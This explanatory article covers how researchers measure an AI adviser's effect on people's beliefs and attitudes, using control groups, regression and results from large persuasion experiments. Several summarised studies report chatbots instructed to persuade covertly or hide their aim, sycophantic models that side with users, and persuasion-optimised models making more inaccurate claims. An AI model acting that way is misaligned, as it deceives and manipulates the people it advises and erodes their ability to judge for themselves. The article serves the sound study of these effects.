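# Measuring how much an AI adviser shifts a person's views

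## What does it mean for an AI adviser to shift someone's views?

An AI adviser is an AI system that a person consults about what to believe, value or do, whether or not anyone has told it to persuade. It is usually a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text how to reply to users. The philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, in 2026 that people already use such systems for political information, therapy and advice on how to act. Some of them come away with different views. To measure how much views shift, researchers typically ask people for their views before and after they talk to a chatbot.

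Suppose that Ana rates a proposed congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre of her city, at 60 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). She discusses it with an AI for ten minutes and then rates it again, at 68. The AI may have caused the 8-point change, but there are other possible explanations. Being asked for the first rating may have started her thinking about the charge. Typing out her reasons for ten minutes might have strengthened her support no matter who or what was replying. People also use such scales inconsistently, so someone mildly in favour may pick 60 one day and 66 the next without having changed her mind. If the study runs for weeks, the news can also change people's views.

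Comparing two answers can also understate an adviser's effect. If Ana would have dropped to 55 after an argument with a neighbour, an adviser that kept her at 60 made a difference of 5 points, even though her two answers are identical. A shift here therefore means the difference between the view a person holds after advice and the view she would have held without it, rather than the change between two answers, which is all that Ana's 8 points measure.

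### Beliefs, attitudes and values

Ana's rating expresses an attitude, which is a favourable or unfavourable judgement of a particular thing, such as a policy or a candidate. A belief is something she takes to be true, for instance that the charge would cut traffic by a fifth, and traffic counts could prove her wrong. A value is a fairly stable standard that she uses across many cases, such as "people should pay for the harm they do to others", which applies to factory smoke and late-night parties as much as to cars.

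Beliefs, values and attitudes are hard to measure separately because a change in one can change another. If the AI tells Ana that a similar charge elsewhere cut traffic by a third, her belief changes, and her unchanged value leads her from the new belief to a new attitude. If the AI instead convinces her that fairness to poorer drivers matters less than she had thought, her rating might again go from 60 to 68. The difference would show only later, when somebody asked her about bus fares or income tax.

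*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the experiments, lists belief change and attitude change as separate outcomes but has no separate entry for values. For belief change, it describes work by Costello and colleagues in which GPT-4 discussed a conspiracy theory over three rounds with people who believed it, and their belief fell by about 21%. For attitude change, it describes experiments by Bai and colleagues with short AI-written arguments for carbon taxes and a ban on assault weapons.

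That gap matters if Torges (2026) is right in *How long is the long reflection?* that beliefs and values change in very different ways. Torges distinguishes learning, which is coming to more accurate beliefs, from becoming, which is changing what one values and how one decides. AI can speed up learning a great deal by supplying evidence and arguments. But if an AI tells Ana that she would come to value something new after years of thought, hearing this does not make her value it now. On this account, an adviser helps change someone's values more as a mentor or friend would than as an oracle would, and a single ten-minute conversation is unlikely to show that influence.

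### The view the person would have held anyway

A counterfactual is what would have happened if something had been otherwise. Write Y(advised) for the rating Ana gives if she talks to the adviser, and Y(not advised) for the rating she would give at the same moment if she had not. The adviser's effect on her is then

effect = Y(advised) − Y(not advised).

If the two numbers are 68 and 65, the adviser accounts for 3 points of Ana's 8-point change, and the other 5 would have happened without it. Nobody can observe both numbers, because Ana either has the conversation or does not. Statisticians call the two numbers potential outcomes. The idea goes back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 master's thesis, and Donald Rubin later extended it into a general account of cause and effect.

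One solution is to compare people who used the adviser with people who did not. But if people choose for themselves, those who ask a chatbot about a congestion charge are probably more curious or more undecided than those who don't, and their views might have shifted more anyway. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people either to talk to the adviser or to a baseline, the condition that stands in for what would have happened without it. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is called the treatment effect.

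Four invented people show why this works. The table gives both potential outcomes for each of them, which no real study could do.

| Person | Rating before | Y(advised) | Y(not advised) | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 60 | 68 | 65 | +3 |
| Ben | 40 | 47 | 42 | +5 |
| Chloe | 75 | 75 | 79 | −4 |
| Dev | 30 | 42 | 34 | +8 |
| Average | 51.25 | 58 | 55 | +3 |

If all four talked to the adviser, their ratings would rise by 6.75 points on average, more than twice the true effect. Suppose instead that two of the four are picked at random to talk to it, and their final ratings are compared with those of the other two. There are six possible draws. If Ana and Ben get the adviser, the gap between the groups is 1 point. If Ana and Chloe get it, the gap is 33.5, which is far too high because the two people who liked the charge from the start are in the same group. If Ben and Dev get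 it, the gap is −27.5. The average of all six gaps is exactly 3, the true effect. Random assignment is therefore right on average, but any single draw can be badly off when the groups are tiny. With thousands of people, these chance differences mostly even out, which is one reason the more informative experiments are large.

Chloe stayed at 75 with the adviser but would have risen to 79 without it, so the adviser's effect on her was −4 points, in the opposite direction from its effect on everyone else. An average effect of +3 doesn't show whether many people respond like Chloe or none do. The experiment can't identify her as one of them because it never observes both her rating with the adviser and her rating without it.

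### Percentage points and standard deviations

Ana's 8 points are points on a rating scale. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, and in these studies the percentages are usually shares of people. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports on 83 people who discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% (16 people) changed their opinion, compared with 31% (9 people) of those whose chatbot gave a balanced view. The gap is 28 percentage points. It is also correct to call this a 90% increase, though that sounds much more dramatic. Neither figure measures how far anyone's opinion moved. The 59% is not an effect by itself, because nearly a third of people changed their opinion even with a balanced chatbot, and there was no group without a chatbot.

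The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers spread around their average. If ratings of the congestion charge follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and an SD of 25, about two-thirds of people give a rating between 25 and 75. Dividing an effect by the SD lets researchers compare results from different scales, such as a 0–100 rating and a seven-point rating. The 3-point effect in the table would be 3/25, or 0.12 SD. But the same 3 points would be 0.3 SD in a population that largely agreed and had an SD of only 10.

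*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) gives results in both standard deviations (SD) and percentage points. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 SD, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

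If the SD were 25 points on a 0–100 scale, 0.034 SD would be less than one point and 0.36 SD would be 9 points. But SDs don't convert to percentage points at a fixed rate. The open conversation had between ten and eleven times the effect of the covert chatbot in SDs, and about 21 times in percentage points. Rounding explains some of the mismatch. Also, answers to a yes-or-no question change only when people cross from one side to the other, so a shift of a given size changes more answers when many people start close to the dividing point.

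*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes an experiment that found a large average shift. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in Britain argue about politics with 19 language models, and their attitudes moved by about 10 points out of 100 compared with a control group. Simon likens this to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

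### Three kinds of adviser

Much of this evidence concerns advisers instructed to persuade. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), the researchers told the model to get each participant to sign a particular petition without revealing this aim, while the control group chatted about neutral subjects such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. In their survey, Noels and colleagues define persuasion as an intentional attempt to change someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a specified direction, and they include only studies in which the model's text had that purpose. This is reasonable for a survey of persuasion, but it leaves out most of what happens when someone asks a chatbot what to think about a tax.

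An adviser that hasn't been told to persuade is closer to the ordinary case. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tested models in their default state and instructed them only not to reveal their name or maker, so nobody had chosen a direction in which to move people's views. Participants rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, and a control group talked to a chatbot about travel.

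An adviser told only to discuss an issue may well have an unintended slant. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) notes that most of the larger models lean slightly to the left on average, and that a single model may be more right-wing on immigration and more left-wing on reproductive rights. It also lists sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user too readily, among the ways chatbots can influence people without their noticing. In a study of slant, unlike other studies, the researcher first identifies the model's lean and then checks whether users' views move the same way. Sycophancy is hard to detect with this method because its direction depends on the user. Someone who would have softened her view after meeting a few objections may just keep it, and her ratings before and after the conversation will match.

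Results for a persuader need not carry over to other kinds of adviser. A persuader picks its best material for one side and pushes everybody toward the same goal, so the individual shifts add up. An adviser that lays out several considerations may move some people up and others down, and a small average can then hide a lot of movement. Kalla also argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because they assign people to openly persuasive conversations that chatbots cannot force on their users. The gap between 0.36 SD and the covert chatbot's 0.034 SD strongly supports that argument. But the covert chatbot argued only when the subject arose, so its figure reflects how often people brought up economic policy as well as how far each exchange moved them. It may therefore understate the effect on someone who asks about the policy every day.

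On the other hand, people may be less guarded with an adviser that seems to have no agenda. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites evidence that people resist opposing views less when they come from a chatbot, because they see it as less biased than a human source and less intent on persuading. A slant in a popular chatbot would also reach very many people, and might push them in the same direction on many subjects at once. A shift of one percentage point is negligible in a single conversation but enough to decide a close referendum. Experiments with persuaders cannot settle whether an untargeted slant has even that much effect.

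### Why moral philosophers have a stake in this

In a 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, MacAskill proposed a "long reflection". Once the risk of extinction is close to zero, humanity would spend perhaps 10,000 years working out what is of value before making irreversible choices. *For A Deep Reflection* quotes a similar proposal from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill explained that he would have AI systems supply arguments and leave judgements of right and wrong to people, at least at first. If those systems had a slant that nobody measured, it could steer people's conclusions even though people made the final judgements.

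### How large, and how good?

A treatment effect measures the size of a shift, not whether the adviser changed people's minds in a good way. Two advisers could each raise support for the congestion charge by 3 points, one by quoting accurate traffic counts and the other by making them up. Simon would call the first method persuasion, because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and the second manipulation.

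The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* sets out the approach behind DeliberationBench, which compares a model's influence with the results of deliberative polls. In such a poll, organisers survey a group of citizens before and after they read balanced material and discuss the issue with one another. The change in their views serves as the standard. By that standard, a shift of zero is not automatically the best result. If Ana opposed the charge because she thought it would cost her ten times the real price, her rating ought to change when she hears the true figure, and an adviser that left it unchanged would not have helped her.

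## How is the size of a shift worked out from before-and-after answers?

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns four of eight people to discuss a congestion charge with an AI and the other four to spend the time on an unrelated task. All eight rate the charge from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Group | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average before | Average after | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
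| Advised | 40, 50, 60, 70 | 49, 61, 63, 75 | 55 | 62 | +7 |
| Not advised | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 37, 41, 55, 59 | 45 | 48 | +3 |

### Three estimates from the same answers

The raw change in the advised group is 7 points. Subtracting the 3-point change among people without an adviser leaves 4 points.

Most of the larger experiments use a regression instead. It fits an equation to all eight people:

final rating = a + e × advised + b × first rating

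Here "advised" is 1 for people who had the adviser and 0 for the rest. The method picks the values of a, b and e that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual final ratings. For these eight people, a = 12, b = 0.8 and e = 6. Someone who starts at 50 should end at 12 + 0.8 × 50 = 52 without the adviser and at 58 with it, so the estimated effect is 6 points.

The regression gives 6 where subtraction gives 4 because the advised group, by chance, had keener people in it and started 10 points ahead. The groups finished 14 points apart, and without the first ratings a researcher would have had to report all 14 as the adviser's effect. If we subtract the changes, we assume that the whole 10-point lead would have lasted, which leaves 14 − 10 = 4 for the adviser. In the regression, b = 0.8 means that a 10-point lead at the start shrinks to 8 points by the end, which leaves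 14 − 8 = 6.

With thousands of people, chance differences between the groups' starting views are small and these methods nearly agree, except for the raw change, which stays wrong at any sample size. In a real study, *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate feminism from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). A control group then recorded a short spoken statement of their views, while everyone else talked aloud with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers gave the model no position in one group, and in the other two told it to maintain one side or the other if it could. They never told it to persuade anyone.

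| Position given to the model | Raw change | Change minus the control group's | Regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.54 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| "Not far enough" | −1.13 | −0.91 | −0.96 |
| "Too far" | +0.18 | +0.40 | +0.38 |

The control group moved by −0.22 without talking to any AI, so the raw change overstates the influence of the model with no position by about two-thirds and captures less than half the influence of the "too far" model. The last two columns have similar values, even though this regression lets the effect vary with a person's starting opinion and reports it for someone who began at the midpoint.

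The model was better at arguing one side. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it, compared with only 24.5% when it argued that feminism had gone too far. Frantzi and colleagues suspect the model itself is biased, since it moved people in the same direction when it had no assigned position. They also acknowledge that there may be fewer coherent arguments for "too far", and an experiment on one topic with one model can't distinguish between the two explanations.

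### Why the first answer makes the estimate sharper

People's views on feminism already varied widely before they used the AI. Their first answers had a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, while the largest effect was under 1 point. If the researchers had looked only at final answers, this variation would have made an effect that small hard to see.

How much the first answer improves the estimate depends on the correlation, r, between people's first and second answers. This is 1 if the second answer follows exactly from the first by a straight-line rule, and 0 if the first is no guide to the second. Adjusting for the first answer in the regression leaves a fraction 1 − r² of the variance (the SD squared). In the voice study's control group, r was .94, so about 12% of the variance would remain. The margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls to about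 a third of its original size. With that correlation, 100 people who answer twice give about as precise an estimate as 860 people who answer once.

Subtracting the first answer from the second also removes old disagreements, but less reliably than regression. If answers are equally spread out both times, the variance of the changes is 2(1 − r) times the original, where r is the correlation between the two answers. At r = .94, this is 12%, about the same as with regression. At r = .3, it is 140%, which is worse than ignoring the first answer, while regression still reduces the variance to 91%.

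The 12% is close to a best case because it comes from people who answered twice within minutes and talked to nobody in between. In the "not far enough" group, the published SDs imply a correlation of about .77, which leaves 40% of the variance unexplained. Second answers were harder to predict in that group because people reacted to the model in different ways. Across all 616 participants, the first answer accounted for 74% of the variance in the second, which is still enough to halve the margin of error.

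### Drifting back toward the average

In the invented data a 10-point lead shrank to 8 points, and something similar happens whenever answers are partly a matter of chance. Suppose that ratings of the congestion charge average 50 on both occasions, with the same spread, and that r = .8. The best guess for a person's second rating is then

50 + 0.8 × (first rating − 50).

Even without advice, people who first answer 80 are expected to answer 74 the second time, and people who first answer 20 are expected to answer 26. Someone who picks 80 may have just sat in a traffic jam or been careless with the slider, and whatever pushed the answer up that day probably won't be there next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

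If an AI argues for the charge with everybody, the drift does little harm, because supporters sliding down offset opponents sliding up. It becomes a serious problem when the AI always argues against the person's starting view, because the drift then moves people in the direction the AI is arguing. The supporter at 80 comes down 6 points, and the opponent at 20 goes up 6 points. Without a control group, a study would attribute this 6-point shift to persuasion even if the AI's arguments had no effect. A control group that the AI didn't try to persuade would show the same drift, which could then be subtracted.

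Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, used the design that is vulnerable to this problem. In their experiment, 403 American adults held a three-round debate with a chatbot, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid. The researchers told some participants that the chatbot was American and others that it was Chinese. It was always GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's initial position, and there was no control group. Participants could answer only 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, so nobody could give a neutral answer. When all answers are scored so that higher numbers are closer to the AI's side, the average rose from 25.41 before the debate to 35.78 after it.

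Some of that 10.4-point rise could be drift, and how much depends on r. The recruitment quotas made supporters and opponents roughly equal in number, and the average participant started 24.6 points from the middle of the scale. Drift alone would produce about 2.5 points if r was .9 and 4.9 points, nearly half of the rise, if r was .8. It could explain the whole rise only if r was below about .6, which seems low for two answers given in one sitting.

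The transcripts also suggest that people really did change their views. Liu and colleagues had another model rate each message a participant wrote, and the positions moved toward the AI's by about 9 points out of 100 per round. An error in the opening rating can't explain movement between the first message and the third. In the voice study's control group, people with extreme opinions did not drift back toward the average. Someone who began 3 points above it was still expected to be 3 points above it afterwards. But that study used an eleven-point scale, and on a scale with six options, a participant who wavers between two neighbouring answers moves by 20 points out of 100.

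So the 10.4 points are probably too high, by an amount that nobody can work out without a control group. Liu and colleagues do not mention regression to the mean among their limitations. It does not undermine their main result, though, because they tested whether the national label made a difference, and drift would affect both labels equally. They found no significant difference in attitude change between the "American" and the "Chinese" chatbot.

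### What an average hides

An adviser that moves half its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10 has an average effect of zero. Averaging the size of each person's change, regardless of direction, would pick up this movement, but it would also pick up random variation in people's answers. If the changes are only noise and follow a bell curve around zero, their average size is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times their SD. For ratings with an SD of 25 and a before-and-after correlation of .8, the changes have an SD of 15.8 points, so their average size is 12.6 points even with no adviser and no net change. In the voice study's control group, where changes had an SD of 0.92, the same rule gives an average size of about 0.7 points, about three times the net change of 0.22.

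Subtracting the control group's average movement helps, but it overcorrects. If those noisy raters get the adviser that moves half of them up by 10 points and half down by 10, the average size of a change rises from 12.6 to only about 15.1 points. Subtraction then gives a shift of 2.5 points, although the adviser moved every person by 10, because many of the pushes happened to be in the opposite direction to the noise.

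Comparing how widely the changes spread in each group is more informative. If an adviser had the same effect on everyone, the changes would be equally spread out with and without it. In the voice study, the SD of the changes was 0.92 in the control group and 1.84 in the "not far enough" group. Leaving sampling error aside, the effect on individuals must then have had an SD of at least 0.92 points, about as large as the average effect. Some of this variation arose because the model moved people an extra quarter of a point for each point further they started from its side of the scale. It is not known whether the model pushed anyone the opposite way.

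An average also counts a one-point change the same anywhere on the scale. Fifty people who go from 100 to 98 add as much to the total as ten people who go from 55 to 45, but only the ten have changed sides. A study can count how many people cross the midpoint, as long as it counts them in the control group too, since people near the middle often cross by chance.

Opinions can also move apart while the average stays the same. If half of a town moves from 40 to 30 and the other half from 60 to 70, the average is still 50, but the SD doubles from 10 to 20. A change in spread also has to be compared with the control group's. Of the four groups in the voice study, the control group's opinions spread out most, with the SD rising from 2.50 to 2.72. The SD rose less, from 2.74 to 2.88, in the group that talked to the model with no position, and did not change in the "not far enough" group. Without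 the control group, the rise in the no-position group might have suggested that the AI was dividing people.

In the study by Liu and colleagues, the SD of the scores rose from 13.80 to 22.15, partly because of the design. After the answers were recoded so that higher scores meant closer agreement with the AI's side, every starting score was 0, 20 or 40, while final scores could be anything up to 100. The narrow range of starting scores also affects the size of the shift when it is measured in SDs. The paper reports a shift of 0.59 SDs, but dividing the same 10.4 points by the SD of the starting scores gives 0.75.

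### An adviser that confirms what people think

A person who already agrees with a proposal may become more confident in that view after a conversation without changing her agreement rating. Partly for this reason, Naveed and Fain (2026) measured confidence separately in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They had 200 Americans discuss three proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the fourth had no special instructions. Participants rated their agreement and confidence on five-point scales before and after each discussion.

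| Version | Any change of rating | Moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy first | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The first column shows no difference between the versions, but three-quarters of the changes with the uninstructed model were toward a stronger opinion, compared with just over half with the accuracy-first version. People who talked to the accuracy-first version also had about five times the odds of losing confidence. This result is less certain, because the overall difference in confidence drops among the four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests.

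In separate tests, the uninstructed model sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, so it wasn't a neutral baseline either. This may be why adding sycophancy made so little difference. Everyone in the study talked to some version of the AI, so the study can't show how many of the 37% would have changed their rating without it. Average confidence rose by 0.38 points, with no significant difference between versions. Some of that rise could come from participants putting their opinions into words.

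Frantzi and colleagues found no link between sycophancy and opinion change in their voice conversations. However, a second AI model classed 87–98% of the conversations as sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison. People did find the sycophantic conversations more pleasant and more persuasive. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others.

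### The largest experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each participant rated three statements about one issue from 0 to 100. The researchers combined the three ratings, which makes the first score steadier than a single answer would be. The participant then exchanged two to ten messages with a model instructed to argue for a position chosen in advance. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and afterwards the participant rated the same statements again.

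The researchers compared participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, using a regression that included each participant's first score. Because the model's position did not depend on the participant's, there was little reason to expect regression to the mean, and the comparison with the control group would have accounted for any that occurred. Between 2% and 4% of participants dropped out after random assignment, with slightly higher rates in some conditions than in others. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis assuming that no dropout's view had changed, and the main results held.

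The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points relative to the control group, and by 15.2 points among those who initially disagreed. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The researchers also randomly varied the models, their instructions and other features, which let them measure what made an adviser more persuasive. In the accepted version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues also report the baseline effect for each gain.

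| Change to the adviser | Gain in points | On top of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | +2.94 | 6.1 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | +3.60 | 6.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 8.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, open models | +2.32 | 7.3 |
| Choosing the most persuasive reply, commercial models | +0.63 | 9.8 |
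| Ten times the computing power in training | +1.59 | 10.6 |
| Information about the user | +0.43 | 8.5 |

A conversation moved people about 50% more than a written message by the same model. Among the instructions, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Two techniques that campaigners use with human volunteers did worse than the instruction to be persuasive: asking people about their own views before arguing, and reframing the issue in terms of their moral values.

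Choosing the most persuasive reply is a form of post-training, which is any adjustment made to a model after it has learned from its main body of text. The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the adviser drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For a small model that can run on a laptop, this raised the effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. A GPT-4o version from March 2025, thought to be the same size but with different post-training by OpenAI, shifted views by 3.5 points more than the August version, a larger gain than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

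They then checked what the models had told people. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its scores correlated at .84 with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50. Each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

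The more persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August 2024 version. Choosing the most persuasive reply lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be the most persuasive, the models shifted people's views by 15.9 points, and nearly 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

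The evidence leans against the idea that the false claims were what persuaded people. Among set-ups with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones were no more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it did not become more persuasive either. But that instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, too small a difference to reveal much about how well falsehoods persuade.

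## What should the adviser's effect be compared with?

Researchers give their control groups very different things to do. In DeliberationBench, the control group chatted about travel, while in the voice study, control participants recorded a statement of their own views. The same adviser can have a large effect compared with one control group and no effect compared with another, even when both results are correct.

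Suppose 4,000 people rate the congestion charge, and a researcher then randomly assigns 1,000 of them to each row of this table.

| What people do next | Average final rating | Adviser's effect compared with this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50 | 9 points |
| Search the web | 56 | 3 points |
| Talk to a rival AI model | 59 | 0 points |
| Talk to the adviser | 59 | |

All three effects are correct. Asking the adviser raises support by 9 points compared with not looking into the matter at all. If people who now search the web asked the adviser instead, their support would rise by 3 points. If people who now use the rival model switched to the adviser, their support would not change.

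Which figure matters depends on what people would do without the adviser. If 60% of its users would otherwise search the web, 30% would ask the rival and 10% wouldn't seek advice, its average effect on them is 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.7 points, assuming that each alternative would affect all users about equally. Researchers rarely know these percentages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, call for research on how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion and how often it displaces nothing.

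### No contact, an unrelated chat, a neutral chat and a text

A no-contact group answers the question twice and does nothing in between. Comparing this group with the AI group controls for the passage of time and for having answered the question once already, but for nothing else. The measured effect therefore combines the effects of the AI's arguments, ten minutes of thinking about traffic, and typing out reasons. A city deciding whether to offer residents a chatbot may want that total, but it overstates the effect of the arguments alone.

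If the comparison group chats about an unrelated topic, both groups spend the same time typing to a bot. Only the adviser's group discusses the congestion charge, though, so if discussing it is enough to make people's views firmer, the adviser's measured effect will include that change.

A neutral chat about the charge would deal with that, as long as the bot is neutral. In one experiment, the "neutral" bot had instructions to make people surer of the views they already held. The voice study on feminism shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" model looked more than twice as persuasive as the "too far" model (0.96 points against 0.38). But the model with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough". With that model as the baseline, the effects become 0.59 and 0.75, so the "too far" model has the larger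 effect. The first pair of figures measures how far each conversation moved people, and the second measures how much the instruction to take a side added.

Researchers use a static text as the comparison to find out what conversation adds to the arguments. In the *Levers* experiments, a conversation moved people about 50% more than a 200-word text by the same model. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found less benefit. Neither tailoring messages to the reader nor drawing the reader into an exchange was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. A text and a conversation rarely contain the same arguments, though. A nine-minute chat has room for many more claims than a 200-word text, so some of the 50% may come from the extra claims. A researcher could hold the arguments fixed by giving each finished conversation to a second person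 to read.

### The person's own web search

People who look things up anyway would probably use a search engine if they had no chatbot. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. Only 9% ticked chatbots on a list of political news sources, so the estimate depends somewhat on how the question is worded.

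The researchers also ran randomized trials with 2,858 people. In the main one, 1,147 people researched political topics using either an AI model (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine. Each person researched only two of four topics (climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19). Before and after, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with eight true and eight false statements.

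The topics that people didn't research serve as a second baseline, close to no contact. Compared with this baseline, research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, though average ratings moved by less than a fifth of a point. AI and search did about equally well. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, research widened the gap between true and false statements by 0.26, and using AI rather than search added only 0.02. AI users finished slightly sooner, in about 18 minutes compared with 20 for search users.

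The phrase "as effectively" is somewhat too strong for these data. The researchers decided in advance to treat any value between −0.05 and 0.05 as no difference, so to establish equality, the whole 95% interval for AI's added effect would have to fall within that range. It runs from −0.09 to 0.13, which means AI users may have learned anywhere from roughly 30% less than searchers to roughly two-thirds more.

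Participants also rated progressive and conservative statements about the topics. AI users and searchers shifted almost identically, with a difference of 0.02. But compared with the topics they hadn't looked into, both groups moved toward progressive statements and away from conservative ones by 0.23, nearly as much as their knowledge improved. If the study had compared AI only with search, asking a chatbot would have seemed to have no political effect. The shift doesn't prove that either source is biased, because accurate information on these topics might favour the progressive statements.

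In further trials, Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with versions of itself that they had told to be persuasive or sycophantic. They found no detectable difference in what people came to believe. This is weak evidence about persuasion because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side and the analysis did not account for which side it was, so opposite shifts in belief could have cancelled out.

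### An AI with the opposite brief

A political campaign may care most about how its AI's effect on a voter compares with that of the other side's AI. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, made this comparison before the 2024 American presidential election. They randomly assigned 2,306 people to exchange three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. People rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump) before and after. After adjustment for starting views, the two groups' final ratings differed by 2.9 points (95% interval 2.0 to 3.7). Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530 people) and Poland (2,118 people) found gaps of 10.0 and 9.9 points when the AIs had their standard instructions.

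Each gap combines two shifts in opposite directions. In Canada, the AI arguing for Mark Carney moved people 4.6 points toward him, and the AI arguing for Pierre Poilievre moved people 5.2 points toward Poilievre. In Poland, each side's AI moved people by about 5.2 points.

The effect of one AI is about half of the 2.9-point gap in the American result, or 1.4 points. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary by two of the study's referees, instead describes the result as a rise of 2–3 points in support for whichever candidate the AI favoured. It contrasts this with political advertising, which probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But researchers normally measure advertising by comparing people who saw an advert with people who didn't. The equivalent figure for an AI is the 1.4 points, which makes its advantage over advertising look much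 smaller. The AI and advertising figures also use different scales.

When the two AIs have opposite briefs, both groups spend the same time discussing the same election with an AI that has an agenda. Comparing the groups should cancel out drift toward the average and the effects of simply thinking about the election. It also cancels out any other effect the two AIs share. If each Canadian AI had also nudged people 2 points toward Carney, the gap would still have been 10 points. The two shifts in Canada were nearly equal in size, which suggests that there was no large shared nudge, but the study had no unadvised group to confirm this.

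The researchers used a control group in Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics. Strong opponents who talked to an AI ended up 14.8 points more favourable than opponents in the control group, and strong supporters ended up 5.6 points less favourable than supporters in the control group. People with less extreme views talked to an AI that argued either for or against the measure, and these two groups ended up 22.7 points apart. This difference is the largest of the three partly because it includes movement in both directions.

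In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the journal's published review file, one of the referees' doubts was that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments. Rand, replying for the team, agreed, and the team added a warning that survey volunteers might respond more strongly than other voters.

Another referee asked about people who left partway through. Of the 2,457 Americans who answered the opening questions, 2,306 finished, and there was no sign that either candidate's AI drove away more people than the other's. The platform did not save partial chats, so nobody knows when the other 151 left. The opposed design gives some protection against this problem because people who dislike chatbots are about equally likely to abandon either AI, so the comparison stays fair among those willing to finish. If one group had had no contact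 with an AI, people who dislike chatbots would probably have stayed in that group, and the groups would no longer have matched.

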